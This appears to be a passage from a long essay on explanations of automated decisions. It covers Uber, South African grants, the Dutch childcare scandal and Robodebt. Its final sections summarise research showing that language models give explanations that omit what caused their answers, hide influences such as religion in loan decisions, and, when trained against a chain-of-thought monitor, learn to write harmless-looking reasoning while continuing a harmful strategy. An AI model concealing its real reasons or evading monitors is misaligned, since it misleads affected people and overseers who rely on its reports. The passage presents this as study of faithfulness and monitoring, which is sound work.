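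PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two findings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French data protection authority, Uber was fined 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The new fine is more than 80 times as large. The two cases concern different conduct, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but the missing reviews seem to have mattered much more than the missing information.

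Adding a human reviewer would not automatically have made the suspensions lawful. According to Mondaq's account of the decision, human intervention must be effective and able to change the outcome. The authority had taken a similar position in a draft published in March 2025. PPC Land reports that the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use it when appropriate. An employee who confirms 300 suspensions an hour would not meet this requirement.

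An explanation does help such a reviewer. The driver can't mention the closed road unless he knows which trip caused the suspension, and the reviewer can't assess his answer without the same information. So a meaningful review usually requires an explanation, even though the ban applies with or without one.

Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years, accounts lost for other reasons, and temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. In the Associated Press's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber says it discontinued these policies years ago.

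Uber has appealed, and the fine may be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge. The rule may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could let a system decide alone even if a human could have made the decision.

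The drivers don't receive the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped them request data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to win them compensation. A right to information can also help start a case. The drivers' requests eventually led to the investigation, though the largest penalty was for something other than withholding information.

### South Africa's social grant

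In South Africa, the main problem was the rules the system applied. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income. It now pays 370 rand a month, which is less than the cost of the food a person needs. Regulations from April 2022 accepted only online applications, and a computer checked each applicant's bank account and government records. Gaffley, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

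The system rejected many people who were poor enough to qualify. The bank check could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The government databases were out of date and could show people as employed after they had lost their jobs. People could appeal only online.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes Judge Leonard Twala's finding that the agencies had managed to "remain within budget by reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people". He also ordered the government to plan gradual increases in the grant and the income limit.

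Better explanations would have helped some of these people. Suppose the system rejects a woman because 800 rand arrived in her account in March. If she learns the reason, she can answer that her sister lent her the money. But if the regulations treat every deposit as income, the system has applied them correctly and her answer changes nothing. Somebody would have to strike down the rule, and an official handling her appeal can't do that.

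The appeals seem to have corrected very little. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the organisations' figures of a 33 per cent error rate for the database checks and a 99 per cent rejection rate for appeals. If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly excluded, a reviewer who looked at their evidence would have upheld about 33 of every 100 appeals, but only 1 succeeded. These are the claimants' figures, and people who appeal may differ from others the system rejects. But the gap is too large for badly written refusal notices to explain.

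The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. South Africa's National Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons, 2026). The judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people who have no phone or internet access, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough. They reserved judgment.

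If the government wins, it can keep rules that the High Court found unlawful, regardless of how well it explains them. If it loses, people could gain access to the grant without ever learning why the system rejected them.

### What gives a duty to explain its force

A case in Amsterdam is a better test of duties to explain, because it dealt almost entirely with them. A court had ordered Uber to be transparent about how it used automation in decisions about workers, after an algorithm dismissed two drivers from the UK and Portugal. Uber didn't comply. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that the court then made it pay the drivers 584,000 euros, plus 4,000 for every further day, a rate at which the first sum would cover about 146 days of noncompliance.

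CK also had a final court decision in her favour, but the city responsible for enforcing it decided that she had already received enough information. Her legal right was at least as clear as the drivers'. The court in their case, however, had set a financial penalty for disobeying its order and had collected it.

| Case | Main failing | What the authority or court did | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
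| CK and Dun & Bradstreet | No adequate explanation | Ordered disclosure, which Vienna didn't enforce | EU ruling in 2025, case returned to Austria |
| Two dismissed Uber drivers | No adequate explanation | Ordered disclosure with a daily penalty | 584,000 euros to the drivers |
| Uber's automatic suspensions | No human review | Imposed a fine of about 825 million euros | Under appeal |
| South African grant | Unlawful rules and unreliable checks | Declared regulations invalid | Judgment reserved on appeal |

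The enforcement record suggests that a duty to explain has force when an authority or court can compel disclosure, check what the company discloses and order a remedy. Without that, a company can send a vague letter and wait. Even where such bodies exist, a person who wants a loan or her job back also needs a right to have the decision changed, which a perfect explanation doesn't give her.

Four prominent cases can't show how often ordinary duties to explain work. Many lenders may give accurate reasons because they fear a lawsuit, and compliance like that never reaches a court. But few companies have much to fear from regulators. PPC Land cites figures showing that the Dutch authority imposed a fine in 0.03 per cent of cases from 2018 to 2023. A company that expected those odds might find it cheaper to risk a fine than to explain its decisions well.

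Courts and authorities have recently been more active. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculated individual scores. Two months earlier, the Austrian authority ruled that certain automated credit indicators were unlawful. Both actions targeted credit agencies. Many lenders use the same agency's scores, so one order could improve explanations for far more people than a case against a single bank.

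Organisations were heavily involved in the cases that got furthest. A French human rights group filed the complaint for the 171 Uber drivers whose case led to the large fine, a workers' data group brought the Amsterdam case, and two campaigning organisations challenged the South African regulations. They could pay for lawyers over several years and compare many people's experiences. The South African claimants relied on system-wide error and rejection rates, which no explanation sent to a single applicant would have contained.

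## What can explanations of single decisions not show?

Suppose a lender receives 100 loan applications from each of two ethnic groups. It refuses 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second, and all 60 get a letter that truthfully gives the reason as "too few years in job". The approval rates are 80 per cent for the first group and 60 per cent for the second, a ratio of 0.75. In US employment law, a ratio below four fifths is a common warning sign that a hiring procedure may discriminate, and a lending regulator would probably want to investigate a ratio this low. But nobody could calculate it from the letters, even with all 60, because they contain no information about ethnic groups or the people the lender approved.

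The ratio alone doesn't prove discrimination. With 100 people in each group, a gap of 20 percentage points would rarely arise by chance. If the lender had refused 2 of 10 and 4 of 10, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the gap. The result also depends on whether one compares approvals or refusals. If the lender refused only 2 of 100 and 4 of 100, the approval rates would be nearly equal, with a ratio of 96/98 = 0.98, although refusals would still be twice as common in the second group.

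The letters also don't show how often the lender is wrong. Suppose that 80 people in each group would repay a loan:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 52 |
| Would repay, refused | 8 | 28 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 8 |
| Would default, refused | 12 | 12 |

The lender turns away 10 per cent of the reliable borrowers in the first group (8 of 80) and 35 per cent in the second (28 of 80). Perhaps people in the second group do more seasonal work, so they change jobs often but repay just as well. The letter is equally true for those who would have defaulted and those who would have repaid. The lender has no repayment records for applicants it refused, but it could estimate how many would have repaid by lending to a small random sample of such applicants.

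Every letter also leaves the lender's own choices unexplained, such as predicting missed payments instead of the money lost after recoveries, or requiring at least three years in a job. An applicant with two and a half years could learn from a counterfactual that she should wait six months. To argue that the minimum is too high, she would need to know how many more borrowers would default if it were two years, and how many more would get a loan and repay it.

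Some people object to scoring altogether. Amnesty International USA presents a report with a human-rights case against risk profiling, or assessing whether a person or group is likely to break a law or rule. Explaining a particular score better wouldn't answer that objection, which would apply even if the score were accurate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and reclaims it from those it decides weren't entitled to it. From 2013, the authority used a model that gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with past correct and incorrect ones. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One of the model's few dozen inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch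 data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

A foreign nationality couldn't produce a high score without other warning signs. If the tax authority had told parents the three main reasons for their scores, many of the lists might have left out nationality, even though it counted against everyone who wasn't Dutch. Instead, parents typically got a delayed payment and a request for documents. The caseworkers couldn't have told them more, because they couldn't see why the model had selected a file.

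The model was only one part of the scandal. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, excludes risk profiles from its scope and concentrates on how officials and ministers pursued fraud. When the tax authority suspected a childcare provider, it stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents without first investigating each parent. If it then found a mistake, such as a missing signature or a contribution that the parent hadn't fully paid, it reclaimed the allowance for the entire year.

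Suppose a parent received an allowance of 10,000 euros but paid 300 euros less than her required contribution. She would have to repay all 10,000. A letter saying "you did not pay your full contribution" would be a faithful explanation, but she couldn't learn from it that the government's own lawyer had advised in 2009 that the tax authority could reduce the allowance in such cases instead of cancelling it.

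Many parents didn't learn even that much. In a case known as CAF 11, the tax authority ended the allowance of 232 families in 2014 and asked them for documents, but didn't say which ones were missing or wrong. Pieter Omtzigt, an MP, told the Dutch House of Representatives that parents sent in papers repeatedly, and that the authority took up to two years to answer objections it was supposed to answer within six weeks.

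The tax authority also judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019, which barred them from a repayment plan they could afford. In a random check, 94 per cent of these judgements were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons properly or to tell the parents, so it doesn't mean that 94 per cent of the people were innocent. However, if officials don't record a reason, neither the parent nor a reviewer can dispute it.

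It took several bodies to uncover all this. In March 2017, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled that the tax authority had broken the rules when it stopped payments in a CAF 11 case. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of all 232 families. Ministers still regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case until 2019, when MPs and journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pressed them for answers.

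The data protection authority had received a tip-off in 2017. The tax authority first replied that it didn't use nationality to select people for extra checks, but its benefits director admitted in April 2019 that its answers had been incorrect or incomplete. Inspectors visited the tax authority's offices, questioned staff and obtained eight of the model's scorecards. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible values of the citizenship input were nine points apart.

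DutchNews (2021) reports that the entire government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after a pledge of at least 30,000 euros to each affected family. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for three unlawful uses of nationality data, which he had accepted were violations (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

Other people had no decision to ask about. The tax authority kept a separate register of fraud signals that covered at least 244,273 people, according to a document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publication service. Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation* reports that the tax authority didn't tell people they were on it and typically denied them payment agreements. The regulator later fined the tax authority 3.7 million euros for this blacklist,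 according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. Someone refused a payment plan could have asked why, but had no reason to suspect a secret list.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, had a simpler fault. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes how the system compared the fortnightly income people reported while receiving benefits with the annual income on their tax returns. For this, it relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over the year. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

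Suppose a woman has no job for 13 fortnights, during which she receives benefits and correctly reports no income. She then earns 2,000 Australian dollars in each of the other 13. Her tax return shows 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate a debt as if she had hidden 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits, or 13,000 in all.

In its first letters, the department told people about the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct their income. In a 2017 investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that these letters left out the dedicated helpline's number and the fact that people could ask for more time. People also had no way to know about the doubts inside the government. According to The New Daily (2023), a later inquiry heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

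The New Daily reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, or about 2,000 dollars each. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, possibly because it includes people who received a notice but didn't pay. The government that issued the statement had replaced the one responsible for the scheme, so it had a political interest in a large number.

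Some people won their cases long before the scheme ended. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, and that several oversight agencies held inquiries, yet the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so the department could accept a defeat in one case and keep using the same calculation for everybody else.

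A Federal Court ruling in late 2019 stopped Robodebt. In 2020, the government settled a class action, reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and apologised, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later confirmed that averaging, as the department had used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The inquiry obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A sealed chapter of its report recommended civil or criminal action against individuals, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

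The inquiry also made damning comments about the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An outside body with the authority to examine a whole system can still fail to stop it.

### When one file is enough

The reasons given for a single decision are often the first evidence of a fault that affects thousands of people. If a Robodebt notice had listed the income assumed for each fortnight, the woman in the example would have seen 1,000 dollars in all 26 fortnights, including for months when she had no job. A legal adviser who saw a few such lists would have suspected the method without statistics. The Dutch families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, also worked from individual files, including the case that reached the Council of State in 2017.

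The lender's letters would be less helpful because each one gives a true and sensible reason. An advice centre could collect them and ask every client about their ethnic group. It might then find that most of the refused clients were from the second group, but that could mean more people from that group had applied. The centre would have good grounds to ask a regulator for the approval figures, though it couldn't calculate the ratio itself.

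Explaining a single decision can expose a bad rule if its effects look wrong in one person's file, as the effects of averaging do for anyone with irregular work. If the rule looks reasonable in every file, its harm may be visible only when many files are compared. Even when somebody finds a fault, somebody else has to check whether it affects other people. Dutch ministers failed to do this for almost two years after the Ombudsman's report.

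### What else should the organisation have to show?

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, argue that transparency often fails because the people who can see a problem have no power to act on it. Disclosure can leave individuals to find the information, understand it and challenge a large organisation. An organisation can also release so much material that the important part is hard to find. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system, including its staff, rules, data and institutions, instead of only its code.

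The Dutch case fits Ananny and Crawford's argument well. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the tax authority's benefits department, reviewed the CAF 11 files and told her managers that the department had acted reprehensibly and should offer compensation. She had access to documents that no parent could have seen, but her managers didn't follow her advice. Parliament received her full memo only in December 2020. The scorecards, however, had a large effect once they reached a regulator that could impose a fine, so the argument is strongest against disclosure to the public alone.

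*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) describes how an organisation could prove that it had followed its own rules without publishing them. In the loan example, the lender would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters calculated from the lending rule. The string wouldn't reveal the rule, but it would allow others to detect if the lender later substituted a different one. After each refusal, the lender would supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the committed rule produces a refusal from this applicant's data. The applicant could check the proof without learning the rule.

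This would prevent the lender from inventing a special rule for one applicant or changing the rule after seeing her file, and it would protect the lender's trade secrets. But the lender with the 0.75 ratio would pass the test, because it applied the same minimum to all 200 people. A program that averaged everybody's income in the same way would pass too. Kroll and colleagues recognise that consistency isn't enough. They suggest designing systems so that their owners can also prove other properties, including some kinds of fairness, but somebody would have to decide in advance which properties to require.

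In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) focus more on whether a model's rule is justified. They distinguish a model that is too complex to understand from one whose rule people can follow but can't see a reason for. An explanation can solve the first problem, but people usually rely on intuition to judge whether a rule makes sense, so they may reject a surprising but real pattern or accept a familiar but harmful one. For example, "too few years in job" sounds like a sensible reason to refuse a loan, so few people would ask for evidence.

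Selbst and Barocas want developers to document why they built the model as they did. The lender would have to record why it chose three years, what data it used and which alternatives it rejected. These records resemble the justifications that Kolářová and Schmude want for people who challenge decisions, but a regulator could examine the records without waiting for a complaint. For example, it could ask whether another rule predicts repayment equally well and refuses fewer reliable borrowers in the second group.

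An input can improve a model's accuracy and still be discriminatory. The Dutch tax authority removed citizenship from its model in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions. The regulator later found its use discriminatory for the period when it apparently did improve them. A record showing only that citizenship increased accuracy would have explained why the developers included it, but wouldn't have justified its use.

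### Audits, statistics, registers and records

These methods detect different faults, and some require access that an affected person will never get:

| | What it can detect | Who can use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one decision | Wrong facts, or a rule that is visibly absurd | The affected person and her adviser | No comparison with other people |
| Outcome statistics | Gaps between groups and changes over time | Regulators, researchers and journalists | The cause may remain unclear |
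| Audit | Error rates, group gaps and faulty inputs | Anyone with enough access to test the system | The auditor may see only part of it |
| Public register | The existence, purpose and owner of a system | Anyone | Organisations may leave things out |
| Documentation | Who chose the target, inputs and threshold, and why | Regulators, courts and internal reviewers | The organisation writes it about itself |

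US mortgage lenders already report the outcome of applications along with applicants' race and sex, under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. A researcher could calculate the 0.75 ratio from data like these, but couldn't fill in the table of reliable borrowers because the data don't show whether people repaid.

Audits can get companies to fix their systems. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, after an earlier audit had publicly named three companies. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, and the other two companies had also improved substantially. Two companies that the first audit hadn't covered had error rates of 22.5 and 31.4 per cent for the same group. Publicity probably helped, although the companies might have updated their products anyway. These programs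 were also easy to test because the auditors could submit their own photographs, whereas nobody can test a welfare system by submitting invented families.

A legal duty to audit has had less success in New York City. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools there have needed an independent audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, much like the approval rates in the lending example. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool unless another law prevented it.

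*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. When a report is missing, an outsider therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

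Enforcement hasn't resolved this uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. An agency that relies on complaints will have the same difficulty as the refused borrowers, because rejected candidates seldom know what software the employer used or how it treated other people.

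Outside auditors of government systems often get only partial access. Fortune (2024) reports that Amnesty examined four of the 60 algorithms that Denmark's benefits agency used to look for fraud, and that the agency had redacted some of the data. One of the four relied partly on nationality. Amnesty could raise concerns about that model, but could not establish whether the other 56 had similar faults.

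A public register would at least show that the 60 algorithms exist and who is responsible for each. Its effect is harder to measure than an audit's because it depends on somebody reading an entry and investigating. The entries also need to be complete. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch told Computer Weekly that the welfare department refuses to disclose key information about tools it has itself assessed as biased. If that is right, a register listing only each tool's name and purpose would omit the most important fact about these tools, which is that they were found to be biased.

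Internal records were decisive in the Dutch case, and gaps in them limited what the regulator could prove. The tax authority said it had used citizenship in its model since 2013, but it hadn't documented how it trained the model before March 2016, so the regulator counted the violation only from that date. An employee citing data protection rules had also deleted the results of searches that counted benefit applications by nationality. One result survived in a colleague's files, but the regulator could no longer establish how often the searches had run or what staff had done with them.

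The regulator was still asking for basic checks five years after its investigation. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax authority to draw up a plan for checking whether its automated selection tools comply with the law, including the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

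## Does a language model's explanation report how it reached its answer?

If a bank's scorecard deducts 15 points for three open debts, the refusal and the reason given in the letter come from the same calculation. If the bank instead asks a language model for a decision with reasons, the model might write that it refuses the loan because three debts are too many on an income of 40,000. That may be the real reason, but the model wrote the sentence by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from the text so far, and nothing in this process ensures that the sentence matches the computation behind the refusal. Because the model has learned from huge numbers of human explanations, it can write a sensible reason for refusing almost anyone.

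If a model writes "refused" and then gives a reason, that reason can't have caused the refusal, although it may describe the cause correctly. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before the decision, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes that the applicant's debts cost her 450 a month, or 13.5 per cent of her income, it can use that percentage when it decides. Companies train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer.

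The steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, but then adds 13 to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. Using 16 would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have corrected the error without writing the correction down. Researchers often overlook this possibility. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine.

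### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see what caused a model's answer, so they supply a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it:

mention rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

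Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the order of the options. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

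In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether reasoning models mention hints that change their answers. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a longer chain is more complete.

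Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, the newest of them from late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 exam questions with and without hints, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint. It did in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did no better in general. The type of hint also made a large difference:

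| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Chain openly relied on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

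Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8 per cent, almost twice the earlier figure for the same model, so his results don't show that newer models are more open than those of 2025. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard, and the model itself may have changed since.

The choice of judge also affects the results. Young's second method, which searched for keywords before asking other AI models about the remaining cases, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. A chain can name the professor and then present the answer as independent reasoning. A search for the word "professor" would count that chain as open, though a stricter judge would not.

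Some of the switches may not have been due to the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model might have given a different answer on a second attempt. If 3 per cent of the 5,976 runs with the "previous answer" hint ended on the hinted answer by chance, they would account for about 180 of the 650 switches, and in those runs there would have been no influence to report. The lowest figure in the table is therefore also the least certain.

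Most people see only a model's final answer, not the chain of thought before it. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains in Young's study but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains and none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but he had told the models to select exactly one option, which did not call for another explanation. Whatever the cause, a bank that sent an applicant only the model's final answer could be leaving out the most revealing text.

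### Adding 36 and 59

A planted hint can show that an explanation omits something, but researchers have to examine the computation inside the model to find out what it did instead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its researchers did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

They found two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit. For example, if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

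Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. Similarly, a model that has read many descriptions of how a careful lender weighs income against debt could reproduce one of them when asked to explain a loan decision, even if it reached that decision in some other way.

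A pupil could still check the answer with the schoolbook method, but the explanation would mislead an engineer trying to predict when the model will make mistakes. The engineer would expect errors in carrying, but the model might instead fail because its estimate was slightly off.

Some of the model's explanations matched its computation. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the model. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing steps that would lead to that answer.

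A bank can't yet check its refusals in this way. According to Anthropic, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be produced by the method rather than the model. People needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan application with two letters attached would be many times longer.

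### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as false. A language model does many things at once, and a few paragraphs can't cover them all. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor's opinion may still describe other steps that contributed to the answer.

They tested this on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the hint test, at least 80 per cent of the chains that accompanied switched answers were unfaithful. The researchers then tested the same chains in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of the experiments, and in up to 60 per cent in one. In another test, they altered the model so that it "unlearned"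 a single written step. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could test in this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90 per cent for Google's gemma-3-4b-it, though it stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. They see this as evidence that the models often leave the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its chains on every question would also reach about 90 per cent, because

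1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A refused applicant gets only one explanation, not 16 attempts at one. When the hints were in the metadata or were black squares beside an answer, extra attempts made little difference, so brevity can't easily explain why the explanations left those hints out.

The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is useful to researchers who want to know whether the written steps contribute to the model's answer. It would matter little to an applicant whose religion affected the decision. If the explanation accurately described her debts but left out her religion, every sentence could be true and she would still be misled about why she was refused.

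### When the model has to write things down

A stronger defence of chains of thought is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without them. People can add 36 and 59 in their heads, but most need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and their written working then shows much of what they did. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tests whether the same is true of language models in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

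METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed to solve in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which are much harder to guess than one of four options, so a model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps. In one, the model had to solve a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, contained in an email exchange, and add 4 to the solution. METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing anything first.

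In 21,272 runs, the models used clues that they couldn't decode without writing out their reasoning. A model plausibly hid what it was doing in only three of those runs, and METR thinks even those may be labelling errors. When the clues were simple enough to decode at once, the models often didn't mention them.

METR's standard for openness was lenient, though. A chain passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of decoding it. A model could therefore pass by writing out the calculation, even if it claimed to have seen it in a dream. When METR passed only chains in which the model stated that it was using a clue, the models were not reliably open even on hard clues. METR had also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because otherwise they often ignored them.

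The generous standard makes sense for monitoring a model for misbehaviour, because suspicious arithmetic can reveal that the model used a clue even if the chain doesn't mention it. METR had another AI model read the chains without telling it which runs included a clue, and this monitor detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used one. It did almost as well with simple clues that the chain never mentioned, presumably because a right answer to a very hard problem stands out if the written work doesn't lead to it.

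It also raised a false alarm on 3.8 per cent of honest runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. A company could have people examine the 475 flagged chains, but it couldn't treat an alarm as proof.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise reports that monitoring chains of thought can reveal far more misbehaviour than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. This advantage may not last if developers train models to produce chains that look good. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which Baker and colleagues rewarded models partly on a monitor's verdict on their chains of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing the harmful strategy. OpenAI now publishes measurements of how much its models' chains of thought reveal, for models up to GPT-5.4, and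 says it will do the same for future reasoning models.

### A language model that screens loan applications

METR's defence applies to only part of a lending decision. A model that has to add up debts from several letters and compare the total with a monthly income may need to write down the sums, and a loan officer can check them. But a model doesn't need written steps to be influenced by a name, a religion or bad grammar. These resemble METR's simplest clues, which models often used without mentioning them. A refusal influenced by them wouldn't look suspicious either, because almost any file contains some acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

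Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such influences in seven language models from 2025. They created 2,500 artificial loan applications and had an AI model suggest details that might affect decisions. For each detail, they made two versions of the application that were meant to differ only in that detail, and compared the models' decisions.

In one pair of loan applications, the applicant's finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It described the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the refusal and an acceptable weakness in the approval, and neither explanation gave religion as a reason. A loan officer who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to object.

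One pair might differ by chance, so the researchers counted how often the decision changed in each direction. If the sentence had no systematic effect, the two counts should be about equal. If, for example, 220 applicants got a loan only in the minority-religion version and 128 only in the majority-religion version, the difference would be 92 out of 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. The researchers found an effect of that size in favour of minority religions for Claude Sonnet 4. The model cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed.

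Other effects in the loan experiment ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. Five of the seven models favoured women, three favoured applicants whose English seemed better, and two favoured a formal tone. The researchers counted an influence as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30 per cent of the decisions that changed.

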